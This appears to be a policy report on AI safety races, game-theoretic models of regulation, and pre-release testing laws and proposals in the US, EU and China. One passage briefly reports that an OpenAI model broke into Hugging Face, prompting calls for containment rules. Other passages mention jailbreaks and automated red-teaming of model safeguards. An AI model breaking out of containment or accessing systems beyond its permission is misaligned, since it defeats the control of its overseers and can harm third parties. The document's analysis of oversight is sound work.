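In the two-developer example, the danger of skipping safety work took only two values. The model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lets it vary. Fernández Domingos and Han based their experiment with paid players on this model.

As in the experiment, two players choose between Safe and Unsafe development, and Unsafe is faster. It moves a player s steps per round instead of one, and s is 1.5 in most of the calculations. Precautions reduce a Safe player's payoff by 1 per round. The players share a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a prize of 10,000, and players who tie split it. An Unsafe player risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p for a player that has been Unsafe throughout.

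The model includes a simple form of monitoring. In each round, others have some chance of discovering an Unsafe player's conduct. If they do, that player earns nothing in that round and a Safe opponent takes the whole benefit, but the Unsafe player keeps its position and can still win the prize.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players to work out which behaviour spreads. They assume that players tend to copy those who earn more, not that players calculate their best choice.

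If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two Safe players share the prize. Two Unsafe players share it too and reach it s times sooner, but each may lose its half in a disaster. As a group, the players therefore earn more by being Safe only if

p > 1 − 1/s,

or 33 percent when s is 1.5.

Safe conduct needs a much higher risk to spread by imitation. An Unsafe player wins the whole prize against a Safe one and half of it against another Unsafe one. A Safe player wins half against its own kind and nothing against an Unsafe one. If a player is equally likely to meet either, being Unsafe wins three times as much of the prize, before counting the extra speed and the risk. Safe conduct spreads only if

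p > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 78 percent.

Between 33 and 78 percent, the players would all earn more if everyone were Safe, but imitation makes them Unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think it needs a rule. Above 78 percent, the danger is so great that players learn to be Safe without a rule. Below 33 percent, players earn more as a group by taking the risk, so a rule that stopped them would lower their earnings.

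With five teams instead of two, the dilemma zone extends from 33 to 94 percent. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one Unsafe team, and that team beats all the Safe ones. A common rule is therefore useful over a wider range of risks when more teams compete.

The chance of being found out appears in neither formula. An Unsafe player needs about 67 rounds to finish a race of 100 steps. Even if others caught it in every round, it would lose about 160 points of income, against a prize of 10,000. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a player lost its income for several rounds after each discovery, and the results for short races did not change. In the earlier example's terms, F is far too small even though q is high.

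Some players in the model start Safe and then copy the opponent's last move, so they retaliate against Unsafe play. This strategy often sustains cooperation in other repeated games, but it doesn't help much in a short race either, because the Unsafe player already has a lead after the first round.

In very long races, by contrast, income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and monitoring becomes effective because it takes away that income. At some lower levels of risk, players in these races are more cautious than is good for their combined earnings, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would leave them better off. Frontier AI has features of both kinds of race, because developers earn money from each model they release but many also hope for a much larger reward from later ones. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field,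 notes that existing models of such races mostly assume that the winner takes everything.

In the smaller game that Fernández Domingos and Han used for their experiment, a rule might need to do less. They calculated that if each player has to be always Safe or always Unsafe, and the maximum risk is between about 52 and 92 percent, a player does best by matching its opponent. Two Safe players then have no reason to change, and neither do two Unsafe ones. A common rule could therefore work mainly by assuring each player that the other will be Safe. Two of the three versions they ran, with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, lie in this range, which may be one reason players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60.

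### Sanctions that slow a developer down

Slowing a player down can work in a short race, where taking away a little of its income fails. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds players who are Safe and punish an Unsafe opponent by slowing it down in later rounds, which also slows the punisher. A company might do something similar by reporting a rival that misbehaves to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to cooperate with that rival.

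Punishment reduces Unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, especially when it harms the punisher little and slows the opponent a lot. It can work even when it hurts both players equally. If a punishment is severe enough to halt both players, the punishing strategy spreads more easily than the Unsafe one throughout the dilemma zone, because an Unsafe player no longer wins anything against a punisher.

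The same punishment can do harm where the risk is low. If it is effective and punishers give up little to impose it, it leads players to choose Safe even when they would all earn more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They see it as hard to avoid, since regulators rarely know how dangerous a technology is until many people use it, and by then it is difficult to control.

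Han and colleagues also tested rewards, with which a Safe player slows itself down to speed up another Safe player. Rewards did not suppress risk-taking where the risk was low. In the dilemma zone, however, punishment usually worked at least as well. Rewards did better only if they slowed the giver a lot but sped up the other player considerably more. They therefore favour rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high, as it may be with new aircraft or medical products.

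The finding about over-regulation depends on whose welfare counts. These models measure welfare as the average earnings of the players. In one version of the 2019 model, a disaster also hurts the opponent, which leaves the thresholds for a short race unchanged, but none of the models include harm to anyone outside the race. In the earlier example, where each of the two developers loses 3 from skipping safety work, they earn 47 each by skipping it and 46 by doing it. A sanction that made them careful would therefore lower welfare by this measure, which leaves out the 5 that outsiders lose for each careless developer. The models show that sanctions can do more harm than good when the danger is small. But they are of little use for judging safeguards against biological weapons or large cyberattacks, where most of the victims would be outside the industry.

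### Pledges with a penalty for breach

Han and some of the same colleagues later proposed a way to punish unsafe conduct without knowing the level of risk. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), players can pledge to be Safe before the race starts. The pledge takes effect only if both players make it. If a player then breaks it, either the other player or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. A player that refuses to pledge may be Unsafe without penalty.

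A player willing to pledge is Safe only when its opponent pledges too, and otherwise it is Unsafe. Careless players therefore have less reason to refuse, because refusing no longer gives anyone the chance to race against a Safe opponent.

Suppose one of the two developers in the first example offers to do its safety work if the other makes a binding pledge to do the same. If the other refuses, both skip the work and each earns 42. If it accepts, each earns 46, so it does better by accepting. It could then earn 52 by breaking the pledge. To deter this, the penalty must be more than 6 if detection is certain, and larger if it is not.

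In the simulations, most players refuse the pledge and take risks when the risk is low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common strategy is to pledge, keep the promise and punish those who break theirs. When the risk is high, most players play Safe without a pledge. Unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone is rarer than when players can punish each other but can't make pledges, and there is little over-regulation. The results are similar when an institution does the punishing. But if punishment is inefficient, some players pledge and then cheat.

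Anthropic's offer to do more if its rivals also do more resembles such a pledge, but its policy provides no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

Pledges have two weaknesses as a substitute for a mandatory rule. First, they might not hold in larger groups. Han and colleagues studied only pairs of players, and with five developers, a single refusal might persuade the other four to withdraw. Second, a voluntary system still needs a reliable test, because Han and colleagues assume that a player always learns when its opponent has broken a pledge.

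More seriously, developers will only agree to pledges that benefit them. If the two developers bear just 3 of the harm, they earn 47 each without a pledge and 46 with one, so both refuse. In the model this counts as a good outcome because the developers earn more, but the people who bear the rest of the harm have no say in the agreement. Voluntary commitments can solve the problem that developers create for each other by racing, but they give developers no reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people.

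### Safety work above the minimum

All these models treat safety as a choice between two options. Han (2022) describes this in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* as a simplification that keeps the problem manageable. Real developers can do more or less safety work, and many already do some that the law doesn't require. A legal minimum might increase that work, leave it unchanged, or give developers a reason to do no more than the minimum.

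In Tsoy's model, companies can do any amount of safety work. The supplier of an AI model can make it safer for all its business customers, and each business can make it safer still for its own use. The businesses have a reason to do so because accidents cost them money, and the supplier has one because it can charge more for a safer model. If a regulator requires less safety than the businesses would choose anyway, nothing changes. A higher requirement increases safety work, although a very strict one could lead businesses not to use AI or drive the supplier out of the market.

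A floor for the supplier alone may raise total safety less than it appears to. Suppose each business wants a total safety level of 10, and the supplier provides 4 while the business adds 6. If a regulator makes the supplier provide 7, the business cuts its own contribution to 3 and the total stays at 10. The total rises only when the supplier has to provide more than 10. The rule might still save money, because the supplier does the work once for everyone.

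In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a floor can even reduce safety. In their model, one company develops a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

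In the simplest version of the model, if the companies split revenue equally and have the same costs, the general developer brings safety to 0.25 without regulation and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which is less than the companies already achieve, the general developer can stop doing safety work because it knows the specialist has to meet the requirement by itself. The specialist does only what is required, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The general developer earns slightly more than before, while the specialist's profit drops from 0.19 to 0.04. Any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way. Below that range the requirement has no effect, and above it safety rises.

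Floors for both companies can avoid the problem. If the general developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both gain because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work brings in. Without floors, they do less safety work than would be best for them jointly, and neither can rely on the other's promise to do more. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly call for regulation.

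Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues model costs and to their leaving out direct competition and bargaining. Neither result is a strong argument against testing frontier models before release. The harmful floor in Laufer and colleagues' model applies only to the specialist, whereas a frontier test applies to the general developer. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. In both models, someone in the market is willing to pay for safety. Where customers do not pay for it, as with most safeguards against biological weapons, developers may do little beyond the minimum anyway, so a floor would add safety work but might also be all that anyone does.

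Unlike those two models, Armstrong and colleagues' model covers a race between frontier developers, and adding a minimum safety level to it gives a more hopeful result for a developer with a lead. Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, that the leader is ahead by 0.2 and that each team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Without a rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, because a runner-up that took no precautions would overtake it if it were any more careful. If a perfectly enforced rule requires a safety level of at least 0.1, the runner-up can no longer go below that, so the leader can raise its own level to 0.3 and still win. The rule makes the leader more careful even though it requires less than the leader was already doing.

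If the two teams are equally capable, both do exactly what the rule requires. The two-developer example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose both have met the legal minimum and could do further safety work, which would again cost 4, delay release and prevent a loss of 8. They face the same choice as at the start, so both stop at the minimum.

A waiting period longer than the required work would give developers time for extra work. A developer that used the wait this way would not fall behind, and it would earn 46 instead of 42. But this depends on the developer still bearing enough of the loss from an accident. If passing the official test protected it from lawsuits or public blame, its own loss might fall below the cost of the extra work, and it would then do only the required work even if it had weeks left.

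## What existing laws and proposals would require before release

No American statute currently requires an AI developer to let an outsider test a model before release, even if the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon and the developer has not built safeguards to prevent this. Legislators, companies and think tanks have proposed several ways to change that, but some of their proposals would still allow the developer to release such a model on schedule.

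### Tests without a power to block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and recommend changes. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

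The developer in the example could therefore release its model with a public warning attached. The warning might still hurt the developer. Business customers could read it, and lawyers for anyone the model later helped to harm could use it, since OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability.

The duty would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would then have to complete each evaluation by a deadline fixed in law, and if a lack of staff or hardware made it late, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated critique of the blueprint, concludes that the requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) writes that CAISI's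 $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models systematically. If several developers submitted models in the same month, some might be released without an evaluation.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would also make testing compulsory without requiring models to pass. It covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train. They would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The penalty for releasing a model without taking part would be at least $1 million a day. A developer whose model did badly in the programme would face no penalty, but the department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

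### Reviews of the developer

Anthropic (2026) published its proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in the same month as OpenAI published its own. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Their duties would concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make those dangers worse.

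A covered developer would have to test its own models for these risks. It would publish the results whenever it released a significantly more capable model, and publish a report on its overall risks at least every six months. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator "regularly". The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's main conclusions.

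Anthropic lists four violations that could lead a government agency to act:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

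Giving an evaluator too little time, as METR complained happened with o3, might count as a violation of the third kind. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer had corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

Anthropic leaves open who would impose these measures. The agency might impose them itself, with the developer able to ask a court for a quick review, or it might have to sue and persuade a judge. A lawsuit makes arbitrary decisions harder but takes longer, so Anthropic suggests a fast track for imminent dangers, or temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them. Another option would let the agency act only on the four listed violations, and not on its own view of a model's risk. The agency then could not act if the developer and a qualified evaluator both found the risk acceptable,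 even if its own experts disagreed.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes a stricter approach than the framework's. He compares frontier models to aircraft and writes that "their release should be blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high standards of safety. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new type of airliner before any airline can carry passengers in it. Under the framework, a developer would not need anyone's approval before release, and the outside evaluation would be a periodic review that need not coincide with a release. The framework lists the power to block a release only under "possible approaches", and Anthropic says policymakers could begin with something lighter.

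The developer in the example could release its model just after one review and sell it for months before the next. However, it would have to publish its own test results at release. It could admit the gap, lie about it or leave out the test, and any of these could bring a penalty.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a similar approach in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft they released in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Developers that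 failed to publish or follow a framework could be fined up to $1 million a day, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court to order a developer to comply.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part of the draft on frontier models into a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the bill's tiers of developers. A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need a yearly audit. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that this audit would cover only whether the developer complied with its chosen framework. Only developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would have an IVO judge whether their precautions were adequate.

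The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the IVO a reason to be strict. The IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the developer would choose and pay its IVO, which would also give the IVO a reason to be lenient.

An IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

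This is a real power to block a model, but Sexton criticizes both the draft and the July bill for not requiring an IVO or an official to judge, before release, whether a model should stay off the market.

### Approval before release

Sexton proposes barring developers from releasing a frontier model that has failed a mandatory review by CAISI or a licensed IVO. The developer in the example would have to build its safeguards before selling the model. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before the public. Any decision to block a model would be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

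Two bills from the end of 2026 involve a decision before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the MONITOR Act, by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, as a full licensing system. IVOs would carry out the assessments, and a developer would need approval for each release. They think the Act would formalise the approval power that the Trump administration already exercises in practice under a June 2026 executive order and its export control powers.

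The SAFE AI Act, a draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the current bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once.

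### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One bill that would write CAISI into law passed the House Science Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

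The July version of the FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, a Democratic member pressed for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties in the same areas, but Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version, like MONITOR and SAFE, leaves stronger state laws in place.

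Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. As of 19 November, its sponsors had published only an outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), released that day, called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, but Hashim and colleagues do not count it among the three serious frontier bills currently under consideration. Sexton's proposal and the two company frameworks are not bills.

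Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The president may also veto it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that the administration prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance to pass modest rules instead of heavy ones.

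The White House has acted without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### State laws that enforce a developer's own standard

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use outside evaluators. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk.

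Under SB 53, the developer in the example would break the law by releasing the model without safeguards against biological weapons if its framework commits it to them. If the framework is vague on this point, the release might not break the law. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it risky to break a safety commitment but also gives developers a reason to promise less.

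New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same model and does not require an outside test before release either. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits aren't tied to model releases, so a developer could skip safety work in February and no auditor would examine it until the following winter.

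### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. They must evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The law does not require an outside test or official approval before release.

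A voluntary code of practice comes closer to mandatory testing. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test a model as part of their risk assessment before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They also send the European Commission a report on the model.

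The Commission can evaluate a model itself when it suspects a problem. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These enforcement powers began in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The developer in the example could release its model in Europe without prior approval, but it would face a greater risk of enforcement afterwards than in the United States.

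China requires official clearance before release. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company carries out the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, and officials then review the results. The Financial Times article *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) reported that officials also asked the models batches of questions, and that the process could take months.

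The tests mostly concern what a model says. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 risks, including undermining socialist values or national unity, discrimination, stealing trade secrets and violating privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics, so that it can't pass by refusing everything.

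The document also bars a company from using a source of training data if more than 5 percent of the source's material is illegal or harmful. A model could meet all these requirements and still be very good at breaking into computer networks, because the tests, unlike UK AISI's simulated attacks, do not measure its maximum ability.

The main designs compare as follows. The row for the FRONTIER Act describes the July version.

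| Design | Covers | Who tests | When | Standard | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | Most capable models | CAISI | Before release, unless CAISI misses its deadline | None fixed | Published findings and advice |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | Before release | None; the developer only has to take part | Nothing; refusing to take part costs at least $1 million a day |
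| Anthropic framework | Models above 10²⁵ operations from developers with high AI revenue or spending | Developer and independent evaluator | Developer at release; evaluator regularly | No significant risk of catastrophe | Fines or a ban on further releases |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Licensed private auditor | Not tied to release | Developer's framework, and whether it is adequate | Fines or a court order |
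| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations; duties grow with revenue and spending | Private auditor; a licensed one for the largest developers | Yearly or continuous | Developer's framework; for the largest, benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Fines; suspension if the danger is imminent |
| Third Way proposal | Frontier models | CAISI or licensed private auditor | Before release, with later checks | Safe to release | No release |
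| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Licensed private auditor | Before release | Government approval | No release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal use and release | Government safety standards | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developer; in Illinois also a yearly auditor from 2028 | Developer at release; auditor yearly | Developer's framework | Fines |
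| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Developer; usually also outside evaluators under the voluntary code | Before and after release | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
| Chinese rules | Public services that can shape opinion | Company or a contractor, then officials | Before release | Pass rates for content and data | No public launch |

### The dispute over a power to block

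Critics of letting officials block a release doubt that anyone can measure a model's risk well enough to justify doing so. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose officials value the benefits at $2 billion and think the worst disaster the model could cause would do $1 trillion of damage. The model passes if the chance of that disaster is below 0.2 percent. A test can show that a model helps novices with a known weapon, but it can't distinguish a 0.1 percent chance of disaster from a 0.4 percent chance.

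Amodei partly shares this doubt. He writes that if a developer gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the least important ones may take 95 percent of the effort while some of the biggest dangers are missing from the list. Anthropic has seen this happen with its own policy, which it could change more easily than a legislature can change a law. For this reason he favoured only transparency rules in 2023 and 2024. He now supports a power to block because he thinks the dangers have become concrete enough to test for, at least in the four areas that Anthropic lists.

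Supporters can also reply that somebody has to make the judgement anyway, and if nobody has the power to block a release, the developer makes it, using the same imperfect tests and with money at stake. Sexton accepts that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and concludes that decisions should be temporary and oversight should continue after release.

The disagreement is largely about what should happen when a test is inconclusive. A licensing system keeps the model off the market until the developer satisfies the reviewer, while the FRONTIER Act leaves it on sale unless the Secretary can justify an order. Poor measurement is therefore a stronger objection to licensing than to an emergency power like the Act's, because under licensing it could keep many harmless models off the market, whereas under an emergency power it would more often let dangerous ones through.

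Another objection is delay. Developers release frontier models every few months, and Sexton warns that government agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A slow review would also hold back models that defenders need to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI's proposed deadline would let a developer release its model even if the review is unfinished, but the models that take longest to review could then be released without a full one. The SAFE draft's evaluators might save time by working alongside the developer's own testers. More funding would help under any design, and both Sexton and the Great American AI Act draft call for a CAISI budget of about $100 million a year.

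A president with a formal veto over releases could also use it for political ends, such as punishing a company over an unrelated quarrel. Sexton points to the export control order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The order followed another company's report of a jailbreak, not a systematic evaluation. The administration later lifted the restrictions but never explained what had changed. Sexton asks whether a competitor with a similar model would have been treated the same way.

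Sexton replies that the White House already has such a veto in practice, so a law with clear criteria would restrain it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tries to do this. Each order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer can demand a quick hearing where the Secretary must justify the order. The bill also makes these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still cite another reason for restricting a model, such as trade policy. Anthropic proposes equal treatment for models with equal capabilities, which would give a company that was singled out an argument to make in court.

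The free speech objection is specific to the United States. American courts are very suspicious of rules that require a licence before publication, and a model's weights are a kind of software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and no final ruling on the point followed. Critics can also argue that a government able to block models for their answers about weapons might later block them for their answers about politics, as China does.

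Supporters can reply that the tests would concern what a model enables people to do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. A court might also treat a model's weights differently from source code, because programmers can read source code but nobody can read weights. Even when the Supreme Court has allowed officials to review speech in advance, as with films in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it has required the government to decide quickly, provide prompt access to a judge and bear the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come close to meeting these requirements, but a licensing system without a firm deadline would be easier to challenge.

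### The cost to a developer that skips the work

A fixed waiting period that starts when training ends would remove a careless developer's head start, but none of these designs includes one. OpenAI's deadline sets only a maximum wait, so a developer can release its model as soon as CAISI finishes. A licence makes each developer wait for a decision, but if the wait starts at submission, a careless developer keeps its lead unless the test finds the gap in its safety work.

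Most of the designs create some risk of detection. OpenAI's blueprint, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, MONITOR, SAFE and Sexton's proposal would have an outsider examine the model before customers get it. Under Anthropic's framework, the Great American AI Act draft, the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law, an outsider may examine the model only after the developer has benefited from its lead. In California and New York, detection depends mostly on what the developer publishes, employees who report problems, and accidents.

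The fines are mostly small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would come to 0.7 percent of its revenue. In the earlier example of two developers, where each earns 50 if they release together, a fine of 0.7 percent would deter skipping only if the test caught about 94 percent of omissions. The European maximum of 3 percent would be enough if the test caught more than 80 percent. Several violations at once would raise an American fine, and Anthropic wants penalties to grow with global revenue.

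Keeping a model off the market costs a developer much more. If the 50 in the example stands for a year's revenue from the model, a 45-day suspension would cost about 6, enough to deter skipping safety work even if the test caught only half of omissions. But under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk, and skipping safety work would often not create one. Under MONITOR, SAFE or Sexton's proposal, a failed test would be enough to stop the release. The delay could deter skipping even if the test missed more than half of omissions, as with the slow retest in the earlier example.

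OpenAI's blueprint has no formal penalty for a bad result, so its effect would depend on how customers, courts and the press reacted to CAISI's findings. A developer that sells mainly to businesses might fear those reactions more than a $1 million fine.

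## Whether the same rule weighs equally on every developer

A law can place the same duties on every developer it covers and still burden one far more than another. The argument for a common test depends on a careful developer staying level with its rivals, which will happen only if the rule burdens them all about equally.

### Procedure, delay and risk

Equal treatment can mean that every developer goes through the same procedure, with the same tests and pass mark, that each loses the same amount of time to testing, or that the government tolerates the same level of risk from each.

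Suppose an evaluator spends 30 days trying to get advice about weapons from each new model. A model passes if its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 people who ask for such advice. Two developers submit models that just pass, and both models reach the market after the same procedure and the same 30-day delay.

If one developer has 200 million users and another has 2 million, the same pass mark leaves the larger developer with a greater risk. Suppose one user in a million seeks harmful advice and each model stops 99 of every 100 attempts. About two of the 200 people who try the larger developer's model will succeed, while only two people will try the smaller developer's model, with 0.02 expected successes. To bring its risk down to the same level, the larger developer would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. That would require a stricter pass mark and probably a longer test, so the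 government could equalise the risk only by using different procedures for the two developers and perhaps delaying the larger one for longer.

Delay matters most in the race between developers, because a developer loses customers when it releases after its rival. But people who fear an attack care about the risk a model poses, so a legislature might have good reason to examine a very capable or very popular model for longer than others. Unequal delays undermine the argument for a common test when they depend on something unrelated to danger, such as a developer's budget or its place in a queue.

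### Costs that stay the same for small developers

Some testing costs are much the same whether a developer has ten customers or a hundred million. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that automated attempts to break the model's safeguards used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion and 10% for a start-up with revenue of $10 million.

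OpenAI chose to spend this much, and a law might demand less. But testing takes staff time as well as computing. During the government's tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, and they stayed there to answer officials' questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A company of 30 people might have to send the engineers who are building its next model.

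A fixed waiting period can burden developers unequally too. A large developer can cover a month's expenses with sales of its existing models, while a start-up with one product and little cash may go out of business. The burden also depends on how often a developer releases models. If every new version has to wait two weeks, a developer with two releases a year waits four weeks in total and one with monthly releases waits 24. The rule would push the second developer towards fewer, larger updates, which might be harder to test.

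### Waiting for a scarce evaluator

If only one body can test models, a developer's delay depends on who else has submitted one. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) doubt that CAISI has the resources to review every model that might be waiting. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months.

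At a rate of one new model every 15 days, a queue forms if CAISI needs 20 days to test each model and can test only one at a time. The first developer waits 20 days for its test to finish. The second submits its model while CAISI is still testing the first, so it waits 25 days, and the sixth waits 45. All six go through the same procedure, but the last loses more than twice as much time as the first. Developers would also have a reason to submit models before finishing their safety work, to get an earlier place in the queue.

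More staff would shorten the queue. A legal deadline like the one OpenAI proposes would limit the wait, but the last developers in the queue might then get the least scrutiny.

### When a follower catches up

An equal delay does not by itself help a developer that is behind. If the leading developer finishes a model on 1 March and its rival finishes on 1 April, and each has to wait 30 days, they release on 31 March and 1 May, so the leader is still a month ahead.

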